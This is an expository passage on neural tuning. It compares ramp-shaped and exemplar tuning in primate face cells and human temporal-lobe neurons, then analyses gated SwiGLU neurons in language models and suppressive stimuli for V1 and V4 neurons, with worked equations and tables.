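Face cells in monkeys allow a more direct test, because researchers have compared peaks and ramps as explanations of the same cells' responses. These cells cluster in several "face patches" in IT cortex, which brain scans can locate. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, used the 19-parameter cartoon faces described earlier to study 272 cells in the middle face patch. They found that 90% of the cells were tuned to at least one parameter, and that these cells were tuned to about three on average. The most common parameters were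 the ratio of the face's width to its height, which affected 59% of cells, and the size of the irises, which affected 46%.

Of all the significant tuning curves, 62% peaked at one end of the parameter's range. Two thirds of those, or about four in ten of all the significant curves, were also lowest at the opposite end. Peaks at the next-to-last values were only a sixth as common as peaks at the end values, but they should have been common if the curves were bumps centred near the end of the range. The range was also wide. The eyes went from almost merging into one to touching the edges of the face, and the most extreme face shapes don't occur in any living primate. A bump centred even further out would therefore have an ideal face that no monkey could ever see.

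Freiwald and colleagues also tested 33 of the cells with all 128 combinations of seven face parts, from an empty background to the complete cartoon. A cell often fired at its maximum rate for both the whole face and several incomplete ones, so it had no single best stimulus in this sense either. On average, the response to the whole face was only 42% of the sum of the responses to its parts.

When the researchers removed every part of the face except the one they were varying, 14 of 49 cells lost their tuning. The other 35 kept tuning curves of roughly the same shape, but the curves were on average 2.2 times as tall when the whole face was present. The steepness of a ramp can therefore depend on something other than the feature the cell is tuned to.

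### Why a ramp along one dimension is not enough

An exemplar cell, which fires most for one ideal face, can also produce a ramp. Suppose two numbers describe each face, with the average face at (0, 0). A ramp cell fires $5 + 3x_1$ spikes, where $x_1$ is the first number. An exemplar cell fires $8 - 3d$ spikes, where $d$ is the face's distance from the cell's ideal face at (1, 0).

| Face | Ramp cell | Exemplar cell |
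|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| (0, −1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| (0, 2) | 5 | 1.3 |

The two cells respond identically to faces between (−1, 0) and (1, 0). When the face changes at right angles to that line, the ramp cell's response stays constant, while the exemplar cell's response falls in both directions. Chang and Tsao designed their 2017 experiment around this difference.

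Chang and Tsao needed a space in which every point was a realistic face. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs, such as points around the eyes and along the outline of the face. The landmark positions described the face's shape. Chang and Tsao then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, which left the face's "appearance", such as skin tone and hair colour. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Each face was then a point in a 50-dimensional space, and they could turn any point in that space back into a picture.

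They showed 2,000 faces drawn at random from this space to two monkeys and recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM), the last stage of face processing in IT cortex. To find a cell's preferred axis, they used the spike-triggered average,

$$a = \frac{\sum_k r_k f_k}{\sum_k r_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the list of 50 numbers for face $k$ and $r_k$ is the cell's response to it. Faces that make the cell fire more get more weight. Applied to the four faces in the table that are one unit from the average, this gives (0.3, 0) for the ramp cell and (0.34, 0) for the exemplar cell. Both results point in the same direction, so the method finds an axis without assuming which kind of cell it is dealing with.

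Cells in the middle patches were tuned mostly to shape, and cells in AM mostly to appearance. In both regions, cells had ramp-shaped tuning along their axes, with the highest and lowest responses at the extremes.

### How the exemplar model fared

The tuning of the AM cells was almost flat at right angles to the axis. Chang and Tsao also simulated exemplar cells whose responses fell with distance from one of the 200 real faces, and gave them the same noise and selectivity as the recorded cells. The simulated cells had clear bumps. To allow for stretched bumps, they then simulated exemplar cells with distances stretched by up to eight times, and the real cells were flatter than these too.

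Even the AM cells that had seemed most likely to represent individual people, those that respond to only a few faces, had a steep, nonlinear response along one axis and almost no tuning in directions at right angles to it. The faces that activated such a cell often looked nothing alike, because they could differ by any amount in those directions.

Chang and Tsao then used the axis to make predictions. While still recording from a cell, they computed its axis and synthesised 144 new faces on a grid, with that axis along one side and a perpendicular direction along the other. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5% as much along the second direction as along the first, and faces that looked very different could produce nearly the same response.

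They also fitted both models to 32 cells. The axis model projected each face onto a line, the exemplar model measured its distance from an ideal face, and both then passed the result through a flexible curve. After being fitted to 1,900 faces, the axis model explained 57% of the variance in responses to 100 others, compared with 42% for the exemplar model. Because nerve cells are noisy, even a perfect model would have explained only about 71%.

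The exemplar model is wrong but still explained 42%, partly because the squared distance from a face $x$ to an ideal face $p$ contains the term $-2\,p\cdot x$, which measures a projection. This term dominates more as the ideal face gets further away. With an ideal face at (100, 0), a step of 1 from the average towards it changes the distance by 1, while a step of 1 sideways changes it by only 0.005. An exemplar cell with such a distant ideal face is in practice a ramp cell. Chang and Tsao limited the ideal face to twice the average length of real faces in the space, so their result counts against exemplar models with ideal faces at realistic distances, which is the version that matters.

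The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the faces. When Chang and Tsao replaced shape and appearance with the principal components of the raw pixels, the axis model explained only 30% of the variance. The cells' responses are close to linear in the carefully built shape and appearance coordinates, but much less so in pixel coordinates.

In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) called the idea of one cell firing for one face a "straw man", since researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode faces. This is a reasonable objection to the paper's claim to have overturned a long-standing assumption. It applies less to the experiment, because the simulated exemplar cells responded to many faces, in proportion to their similarity to the ideal one.

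Chang and Tsao found a similar result in a small convolutional network they trained to recognise 500 people from different views. The axis model explained 80% of the variance in the responses of the final layer's units, compared with 67.5% for the exemplar model, even though the task might have encouraged the network to form one tuning peak per person.

### Reconstructing a face from 205 cells

If each response is a weighted sum of a face's 50 numbers plus a constant, linear regression should recover the numbers from the responses. Chang and Tsao fitted the regression to 1,999 faces, used it to predict the numbers for the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. The pictures they built from these predictions closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Using the predicted numbers, they could pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

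The reconstructions that made the paper famous are weaker evidence for ramps than the flat tuning is. In one of Chang and Tsao's simulations, each of 2,000 units responded according to how far a face was from that unit's ideal face. No single unit was close to linear, yet the 40 strongest patterns of activity across the population were almost perfectly linear in the face's features. A linear decoder can therefore succeed even when every cell has an ideal face.

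### Axes that change

Later experiments in monkeys still support ramp-shaped tuning but cast doubt on the idea that each cell has one fixed axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* compared the axes that cells use for familiar and unfamiliar faces, mixing 36 monkey faces that the animals knew with 1,000 that they didn't. At first, AM cells used much the same axis for both groups, but the two axes diverged from about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared.

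A general weakening of the response to familiar faces can't explain this. Weakening would preserve the order of the responses, so the face furthest along the ramp would still produce the strongest. But for familiar faces, the strongest response often came from a face near the middle of the ramp. Lowering the contrast of the faces, which should only weaken the response, left the axis unchanged.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found a larger change that also occurs with unfamiliar faces. They recorded responses to up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each image with 60 numbers derived from a late layer of AlexNet. They then fitted one axis to each cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects, in 20-millisecond windows.

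Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the two axes roughly agreed, both pointing towards the part of the space where faces lie, which is useful for detecting a face. Then the face axis reversed along the two main dimensions in 62% of cells in the middle lateral patch and 57% of cells in AM. Faces that had just produced a cell's strongest responses now tended to produce its weakest. The switch took less than 20 milliseconds, and the object axis didn't change. Cells also became tuned to finer differences, such as the distance between the eyes. With enough cells, Shi and colleagues could identify faces better from the later responses than from the earlier ones. A decoder trained on responses from one period failed completely on those from the other.

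Strong firing alone doesn't trigger the reversal. Pictures of animal bodies without faces drove some cells harder than certain faces did, but only the faces caused a reversal. The reversal also came later in AM than in the middle lateral patch, which makes feedback from AM an unlikely cause. Shi and colleagues suggest that connections within each patch produce it, and a model in which neurons inhibit their neighbours reproduced the reversal.

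Chang and Tsao decoded faces from spikes counted between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that contains both codes, so each axis they found is probably an average of two different axes. The tuning is still ramp-shaped within each short window. A ReLU unit in a feedforward network, by contrast, has the same weights for every input, and when Shi and colleagues ran their analysis on AlexNet's units, the face and object axes matched.

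### Bounded regions in the human brain

Recordings from people challenge ramp-shaped tuning more directly. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied neurosurgical patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus, two structures beyond the visual cortex that help form memories. The patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. A face-recognition network converted each photograph into thousands of numbers, and the t-SNE method used these to arrange the photographs on a flat map, with similar faces close together.

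For each neuron, Cao and colleagues weighted every photograph's place on the map by the firing rate it had produced, then smoothed the result. They compared this with 1,000 maps made after shuffling the responses among the photographs, and counted a patch where the real values were reliably higher as the neuron's region. Between 114 and 166 of 1,577 neurons had a region, depending on which of six network layers supplied the map. A typical region covered between 2.5% and 11% of the map. Some neurons that had seemed to respond to several unrelated celebrities turned out to respond to people who looked alike, and regions found with celebrities also predicted which strangers' faces would produce stronger responses. An axis code explained only a small proportion of the neurons, no more than they would expect by chance.

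This supports only part of the prototype view. The method detects where a neuron fires more than chance predicts, but gives little information about whether the response falls off gradually or evenly from a centre. The map also distorts the space, because t-SNE has to flatten it. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports similar bounded regions for units in a face-recognition network. Each of those units computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it has an axis by construction. A bounded region on the map therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out a ramp-shaped response.

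Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, avoided the bent map and linked the two codes. They recorded electrical activity from the ventral temporal cortex, the human counterpart of the monkey's IT cortex, while 14 patients viewed 500 photographs of objects. In the fusiform gyrus, a part of this cortex, just over 40% of the recording channels that responded to images had an axis code. The most common axis ran from natural to artificial objects, and the next most common separated animate from inanimate objects. Models fitted to one set of photographs also predicted responses to another.

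However, each channel picks up the combined firing of many neurons. Adding up many peaked tuning curves with different centers can produce a ramp, as the simulation of distance units suggests, so these recordings don't establish that individual human neurons have ramps. Carlin and Kriegeskorte's fMRI comparison of ramps and exemplars has the same problem.

The researchers then used the channels' axes to build a flat map of the objects, this time with principal component analysis, a linear method. Of 928 single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, 106 (11%) had a bounded region on this map. The regions contained 20 to 30 images on average, often only some of the images from each of several categories. Activity in these memory areas was also synchronised with activity in the visual cortex, more strongly for channels with an axis code than for others. Cao, Zhang and colleagues propose that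 the memory areas build their regions from the axes of the visual cortex.

The arithmetic for this is simple. Take four ReLU units that respond to the right, left, upper and lower halves of a map, with outputs $\max(0,x)$, $\max(0,-x)$, $\max(0,y)$ and $\max(0,-y)$. Each is a ramp with a threshold at the centre. A fifth unit that subtracts all four from 1, and applies a ReLU to the result, gives

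$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - |x| - |y|\right).$$

Its response is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at (0.5, 0), and zero wherever $|x| + |y|$ is 1 or more, for example at (0.5, 0.5). Two layers of ramps can make a bump, so finding bumps late in a system is not evidence against ramps earlier. We don't know whether the human brain uses anything like this circuit.

### What the next stage needs

Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, argues that whether neurons should have peaked or ramp-shaped tuning curves depends on what other neurons do with their signals. In Salinas's model, a few noisy sensory neurons respond to a stimulus that varies along one dimension, and a larger number of motor neurons each take a weighted sum of the sensory neurons' outputs. Each motor neuron has a target response for every value of the stimulus. The best sensory tuning curves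 are those that let the motor neurons come closest to their targets, assuming the best possible weights.

The motor targets matter only through how similar they are to one another. With $M$ equally likely stimuli and $n$ noiseless sensory neurons, the smallest possible error is

$$E_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the variation in the targets one shared pattern accounts for. The $M$ values are ordered from largest to smallest and add up to $M$. If there are 50 stimuli and the two largest values are 30 and 10, two well-chosen neurons reduce the error to 0.2.

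This formula doesn't determine the shapes of the tuning curves, because the weights can undo any reversible mixing of them. If two curves $f$ and $g$ work, so do $f + g$ and $f - g$. Salinas therefore searched by computer for the best set of curves, allowing only those that had a single peak or that rose or fell throughout. The best curves had peaks when the targets oscillated, and rose or fell steadily when the targets did. Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced steadily rising or falling curves. A second search, which allowed curves of any shape but required most weights to be zero, gave similar results.

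Salinas's examples make the idea plausible. An animal has more reason to react to firm pressure on the skin than to light pressure, so we might expect ramps for pressure. It has no similar reason to react more as a bar's angle increases, so we might expect peaks for angle, and likewise for the orientation of a curve. For an object's distance in front of or behind the point where the eyes are focused, the model predicts a mixture of peaks and ramps, which other researchers have found in visual area V4. But in all these cases Salinas assumed targets based on what the animal plausibly needs to do, rather than measuring them. We can't use the theory to predict a tuning shape until we know what the next stage computes.

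Faces also complicate the simple version of the rule, in which peaked targets call for peaked inputs. Chang and Tsao trained a one-layer network to respond to each of 200 faces and no other, which is about as peaked as a target can be. The network had 200 input units that measured either projections or distances. Distance units did better when the faces varied in only a few dimensions, but above six dimensions projections did just as well. With only ten input units, projections were better above three dimensions. Salinas's stimuli vary along a single line, where a threshold on a ramp can't separate a middle value from both its neighbours. With many dimensions, almost every face is the most extreme of the 200 in some direction, and a ramp along that direction with a high enough threshold will respond to that face alone.

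## Gated neurons, whose response depends on a second condition

The tomato neuron, the curve detectors and AlexNet's units each compute one weighted sum of their inputs, so their level sets are flat in terms of those inputs. Most current language models use neurons that compute two weighted sums and multiply the results. In the standard design, SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\times(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

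and the neuron adds $a(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the normalised residual-stream vector, and training sets all three weight vectors. The first dot product is the gate input and the second is the linear input. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

SiLU, the gate function in SwiGLU, resembles a smoothed ReLU: SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Unlike ReLU, it dips below zero for negative inputs, reaching −0.28 at around −1.3 before climbing back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, while Gemma models use a close relative, GeGLU, whose gate function dips only to −0.17.

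In the earlier example of a neuron that responds to money only in legal contracts, the gate vector would pick out contracts and the linear input vector would pick out money. A SwiGLU gate is graded rather than on or off, so the more a passage looks like a contract, the more steeply the response rises with money.

### Four combinations of signs

Each of the two inputs can be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

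| Gate input | Linear input | SiLU of the gate input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 |

The activation has the same sign as the linear input when the gate is open (a gate input above zero). When the gate is closed, the activation has the opposite sign and at most 0.28 times the magnitude of the linear input. A positive activation can therefore come from an open gate with a positive linear input or a closed gate with a negative one, and in real models these two cases can occur in quite different kinds of text.

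The sign of the activation also cannot be interpreted without the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that negating both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged.

### Curved level sets

With a gate input of 1, an activation of 5.3 requires a linear input of 7.2. The required linear input falls to 3 when the gate input is 2, and to 1.3 when it is 4. These points lie on a curve that bends away from the origin, so the neuron needs a reasonable amount of both inputs, which makes it more selective than one with flat level sets. The level set also has a second piece on the closed side of the gate, where the linear input has to be −19 or lower.

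No single direction can describe this response unless the gate and linear weight vectors are parallel. The activation is zero where either the gate input or the linear input is zero, and these two flat boundaries cross. If the response depended on only one direction, its level sets would be parallel and could not cross. A linear probe that reads only $x$ has the same difficulty with a gated feature.

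There is no ideal input either, if inputs can have any length. Doubling the gate and linear inputs from (2, 3) to (4, 6) more than quadruples the activation, from 5.3 to 23.6, and doubling them again raises it further.

Normalisation gives the neuron a best input but doesn't make the prototype view fit, whereas it partly did so for neurons without a gate. Suppose the two weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and every input has length 5. The activation peaks at 12.2 for an input roughly midway between the two vectors. It reaches −12.2 at the mirror image of that input, where the linear input has the opposite sign, and it has a second, much lower peak of 1.3 where both inputs are negative. The activation also falls at different rates in different directions from the main peak. Turning the input 46° towards the linear input's weight vector reduces the activation to zero, because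 the gate input is then zero, while turning it 46° in a direction at right angles to both weight vectors reduces the activation only to 5.5.

### What the angles between the weight vectors reveal

The angle between a gated neuron's two input vectors determines how far its activation depends on two directions rather than one. If the vectors were parallel, the activation would depend on only one direction and its level sets would be flat. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angles between all three weight vectors for every MLP neuron in 12 models and found that the gate and linear input vectors are mostly close to perpendicular, so most gated neurons respond to two directions.

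They then sorted the neurons into six classes, according to whether a neuron writes something similar to what it reads. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ can be reversed together, the sign of the cosine between gate and output carries no information on its own. The last column combines their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B.

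| Class | Linear input and output | Gate and output, ignoring sign | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

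A conditional enrichment neuron might read "money" and, if the gate detects a contract, write more "money". A conditional depletion neuron would remove "money" under the same condition. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the linear input sets the amount. OLMo-7B has only 267 enrichment or depletion neurons with all three vectors roughly aligned. These come closest to detecting one thing and then adding or removing it.

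The mix of neuron types changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between linear input and output is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, but the layers that follow have almost none. Conditional depletion neurons reach 17% in one middle layer of OLMo-1B. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier layers add concepts related to those the model has already detected, and that the last layers remove information not needed to predict the next word, but they had not yet tested this by removing neurons.

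The cutoff of 0.5 makes the largest class look more uniform than it is. OLMo-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two such random vectors usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a neuron at 0.4 is far from orthogonal in the usual sense. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons, the cosines did not cluster around zero. Hardly any cosines come close to 1, so even enrichment neurons write something related to what they read rather than an exact copy.

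A gated neuron's two input vectors can be at right angles and still test for the same concept. A neuron near the end of OLMo-7B promotes the word "there". Its gate and linear input vectors have a cosine of −0.03, yet both respond to contexts that suit words such as "here". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both can test for a concept that lies along (1, 1). Requiring both inputs to be positive narrows the region of strong positive response from a half-plane to a quarter of the plane, which makes the neuron a more precise detector.

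### What top-activating examples leave out

Lists of top-activating examples show when a neuron fires, but not whether it then reinforces or removes what it detected. They also miss small but meaningful responses. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded the strongest examples separately for each of the four sign combinations of the gate and linear inputs, over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector close to the word "again". Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, but the ones clearly related to "again" occur when both inputs are negative and never exceed 1.58, so a list of the largest activations of either sign would leave them out. The neuron isn't barely active in these cases, because a closed gate can only produce 1.58 if the linear input is below about −5.6.

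The same neuron also shows that relying on weights alone can mislead. In 67.7% of cases, its gate input was positive and its linear input negative, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two inputs to have the same sign most of the time because the gate and linear input vectors are similar.

Weights can nevertheless improve descriptions of neurons. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, searched near each weight vector for directions that strongly affect a small set of words, hiding the words already found before each new search. They described each direction separately and merged the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons on two models, the merged descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating examples. The language model that wrote the new descriptions also saw activating examples for each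 direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using weights. But it suggests that a single summary of a neuron's top examples loses a lot.

### What closed gates let through

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026, *Closed Gates Leak*) found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any given token in ten gated models. A closed gate still passes a small negative multiple of the linear input. A conditional enrichment neuron therefore removes a little of the direction it would otherwise reinforce when its gate is closed, so its class name describes only what it does when the gate is open.

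Each of these leaks is tiny, but they add up. In many models, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the previous layer's output with random vectors that had the same overall statistics but no particular content. In the models where the effect was clearest, the next layer's output opposed these almost as strongly, which weighs against the earlier interpretation that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. When they set the closed side of the gate to zero in one MLP block at a time, the average cosine between adjacent layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B.

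The closed side also matters to the models' predictions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed it while training the same two models further, and the loss rose by 0.165 in one and 0.341 in the other. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) traces part of models' handling of grammar to negative pre-activations in a small group of neurons.

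This affects how we should read the six classes. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated models in which about five neurons in six write against the direction that activates them. Judged by their weights, the gated models look very different, with far more enrichment than depletion. But Oh and colleagues caution that when a gate is usually closed, the sign taken from the weights can differ from the neuron's effect when the model runs. Some of the apparent difference between the two designs may therefore disappear in running models.

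### A gate that peaks and falls

An open gate has no upper limit. SwiGLU spread after a comparison in 2020 found that it outperformed ungated ReLU and GELU layers, which didn't establish that the gate has to keep rising. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested this by replacing SiLU with a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero:

$$\phi(g) = c_0\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{sech}(g).$$

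They call this design MemGLU. The constant $c_0$ scales the gate so that its outputs have the same typical size as SiLU's at the start of training. With $c_0 = 1$, the two gates compare as follows.

| Gate input | SiLU | MemGLU |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| −0.88 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.04 |

The main change is on the positive side. The table lists a deeper negative dip, but the scaling used in the main experiments brings it to between −0.30 and −0.35, close to SiLU's −0.28. However, MemGLU's positive and negative sides are equally strong, so it acts more like a switch for the sign of the response than a gate that opens and closes.

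Ge and colleagues trained three pairs of language models at each of two sizes, 9 million and 30 million parameters. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. At 9 million parameters, MemGLU's final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's (5.720 against 5.727). At 30 million, it was 0.12% higher (3.558 against 3.554). All three pairs at each size differed in the same direction.

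Models trained with SwiGLU nevertheless depended on the open-ended part of the gate. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, where MemGLU peaks, but they accounted for 55% of the summed squares of the neurons' activations. With MemGLU, 4% of gate inputs were above 0.88, and they accounted for 9% of the sum. Ge and colleagues then altered the gates of the trained SwiGLU models for inputs above 0.88, without retraining the models.

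| Change to large gate values | Rise in loss, 9M | Rise in loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Faded smoothly towards zero | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

Even the mildest change, a cap, raised the larger model's loss about 28 times as much as training with MemGLU from the start did. So if removing part of a trained network damages it, that shows the network uses the part, but not that the task requires it. Ge and colleagues infer that training adapts to whatever gate is available, and these small models don't seem to need the ever-rising gate that SwiGLU provides.

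This doesn't extend to ramps in general, because MemGLU changes only the gate and leaves the linear input unbounded. If the gate input stays at 0.88, a MemGLU neuron's activation is a plain ramp along $w_{\text{in}}$, rising in one direction and falling in the other. To test whether a model can do without ramps, researchers would have to bound both factors.

A network may also need more training to adapt to losing part of the gate. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models from scratch without the closed side, in a 60-million-parameter configuration, and these needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary gated models reached after 5.7 billion.

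The MemGLU models are also very small. Their published dimensions imply 3,072 and 10,240 gated neurons, compared with OLMo-7B's 352,256. The smaller models' loss of 5.7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 300, so they had learned little about language. Larger models have room for rarer and more specific features, which might benefit more from a wide range of gate values. The results are weak evidence for this, since MemGLU went from slightly better to slightly worse at 30 million parameters, and every change to the trained gates did more harm. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger MemGLU models also trained on ten times as much text, so model size may not be the reason for the difference.

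## Neurons with different meanings at their positive and negative ends

When its gate is open, a SwiGLU neuron can have a large positive or a large negative activation. A nerve cell's firing rate can't go below zero, but if the cell fires steadily at rest, some stimuli can raise its rate and others can lower it. Describing only what produces the highest responses in either kind of neuron may leave out half of what it does, but not always, because a low response sometimes means only that the preferred stimulus is missing.

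### Three kinds of low end

Take three neurons that all respond most strongly to red surfaces.

| Neuron | Red wall | Grey wall | Green wall | Striped grey wall | Striped red wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Opposite ends | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Unrelated ends | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The one-sided neuron gives the same response to everything that isn't red, so its low end carries no other information. The neuron with opposite ends places every wall on a scale from green to red. The neuron with unrelated ends has a response that rises with red and falls with stripes. A plain grey wall and a striped red one both produce a response of 5 from this neuron, so that response is ambiguous.

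We can test whether a neuron is one-sided by comparing its lowest-scoring inputs with a neutral input, such as a blank screen, and with one another. If the low end carries information, these inputs produce a lower response than the blank screen and have something in common. We need more than one neuron to tell whether the two ends are opposites, because with a single neuron we could always call stripes the opposite of red. If many neurons prefer red and all of them respond least to green, the ends are opposites, but if one of them responds least to stripes, another to dots and another to faces, the ends are unrelated.

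A neuron can have unrelated meanings at its two ends without having an unusual response function. If $x_1$ is redness and $x_2$ is stripiness, the last neuron in the table computes $5 + 5x_1 - 5x_2$, which is an ordinary ramp along a direction from stripes to red.

Researchers often start with a simpler measure, the skewness of a neuron's responses $r_i$ to a large set of $n$ inputs:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}\right)^3,$$

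where $\bar r$ is the mean response and $s$ is the standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. A neuron that outputs 1 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has a skewness of 2.7. High skewness suggests a one-sided neuron, but low skewness doesn't establish that both ends mean something. A weighted sum of many features with random weights also tends to have a symmetric distribution.

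### Searching for images that suppress a neuron

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes recordings from 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, each set from two monkeys. In each session, the researchers showed a monkey between 7,500 and 15,000 photographs and other realistic images for 120 milliseconds each. That is too few images to reliably find the one that activates a neuron least, so the researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and searched this "digital twin". They kept the twins whose predictions for new images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses, which left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4.

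They then ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin. They called a neuron "non-sparse" if its predicted responses had a skewness below 2, as was the case for 315 V1 neurons and 168 V4 neurons. These neurons tended to fire faster than the others while the monkey looked at a blank grey screen, which makes sense because a neuron that is silent at rest can't fire less.

The researchers looked for suppressive images by picking the lowest-scoring of the 1.2 million photographs and by running activation maximisation in reverse to synthesise images with a low predicted response. All the images had the same overall contrast within the part of the picture that the neuron responds to, so faintness alone was unlikely to explain a low response.

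For all 168 V4 neurons and 281 of the 315 V1 neurons, the ten lowest-scoring photographs resembled one another more than they resembled random photographs. The researchers measured resemblance with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. Some resemblance is expected, though, because a twin that gives similar images similar scores will tend to have similar images at both extremes.

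The real V1 neurons matched neither simulated simple cells nor simulated complex cells, the two textbook types. A simple cell responds to an edge with, for example, its left side bright. The simulated one responded least to patterns like the one it responded to most, but with the bright and dark parts shifted, so its two ends were opposites. The images that the simulated complex cell responded to least had nothing in common, so it was one-sided. The real neurons' lowest-scoring images differed from their highest-scoring ones in orientation, texture and stripe spacing.

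The researchers could check these predictions against recorded responses only for the test images that the monkeys had seen several times, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. When a twin ranked one of these images lowest, a non-sparse neuron usually fired below its resting rate. For sparse neurons, the image ranked lowest could fall almost anywhere in the ranking by recorded response, as we would expect if the low end carries no information. The researchers tested the suppressive images from the larger search only on other models.

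Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, trained a model of each V4 neuron they recorded in monkeys, ran about 500,000 photographs through it, and selected the ten with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest. In the next recording session, they showed the monkeys these images mixed with about 750 random photographs. The typical response to the images predicted to be highest exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random photographs, while the typical response to those predicted to be lowest exceeded only 5.5%.

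The neurons also fired less during the suppressive images than during the blank grey screen that followed. A neuron may fire faster than usual just after suppression ends, so that screen is an imperfect baseline. But the dual-feature study measured its baseline before the first image of each trial and also found responses below it. Some V4 neurons therefore fire less during particular vivid images than when no image is shown.

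### What the low end adds to a prediction

Knowing a neuron's lowest-scoring image can help to predict its other responses, but only a little. The dual-feature study measured how similar each of 200,000 rendered images was to a V4 neuron's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images. A weighted sum of the two similarities explained on average 23% of the variance in the twins' responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When random images replaced both extremes, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing either extreme alone made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons, but for sparse neurons only replacing the highest-scoring image did. The results for non-sparse neurons are consistent with both ends being meaningful, but 77% of the variance is still unexplained, even though a twin's responses contain no noise.

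Gondur and colleagues tested prediction differently, by training new networks to imitate their V4 models from a limited number of images. With fewer than 5,000 images, training on a mixture of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones worked better than training on random images. Training on either extreme alone worked worse.

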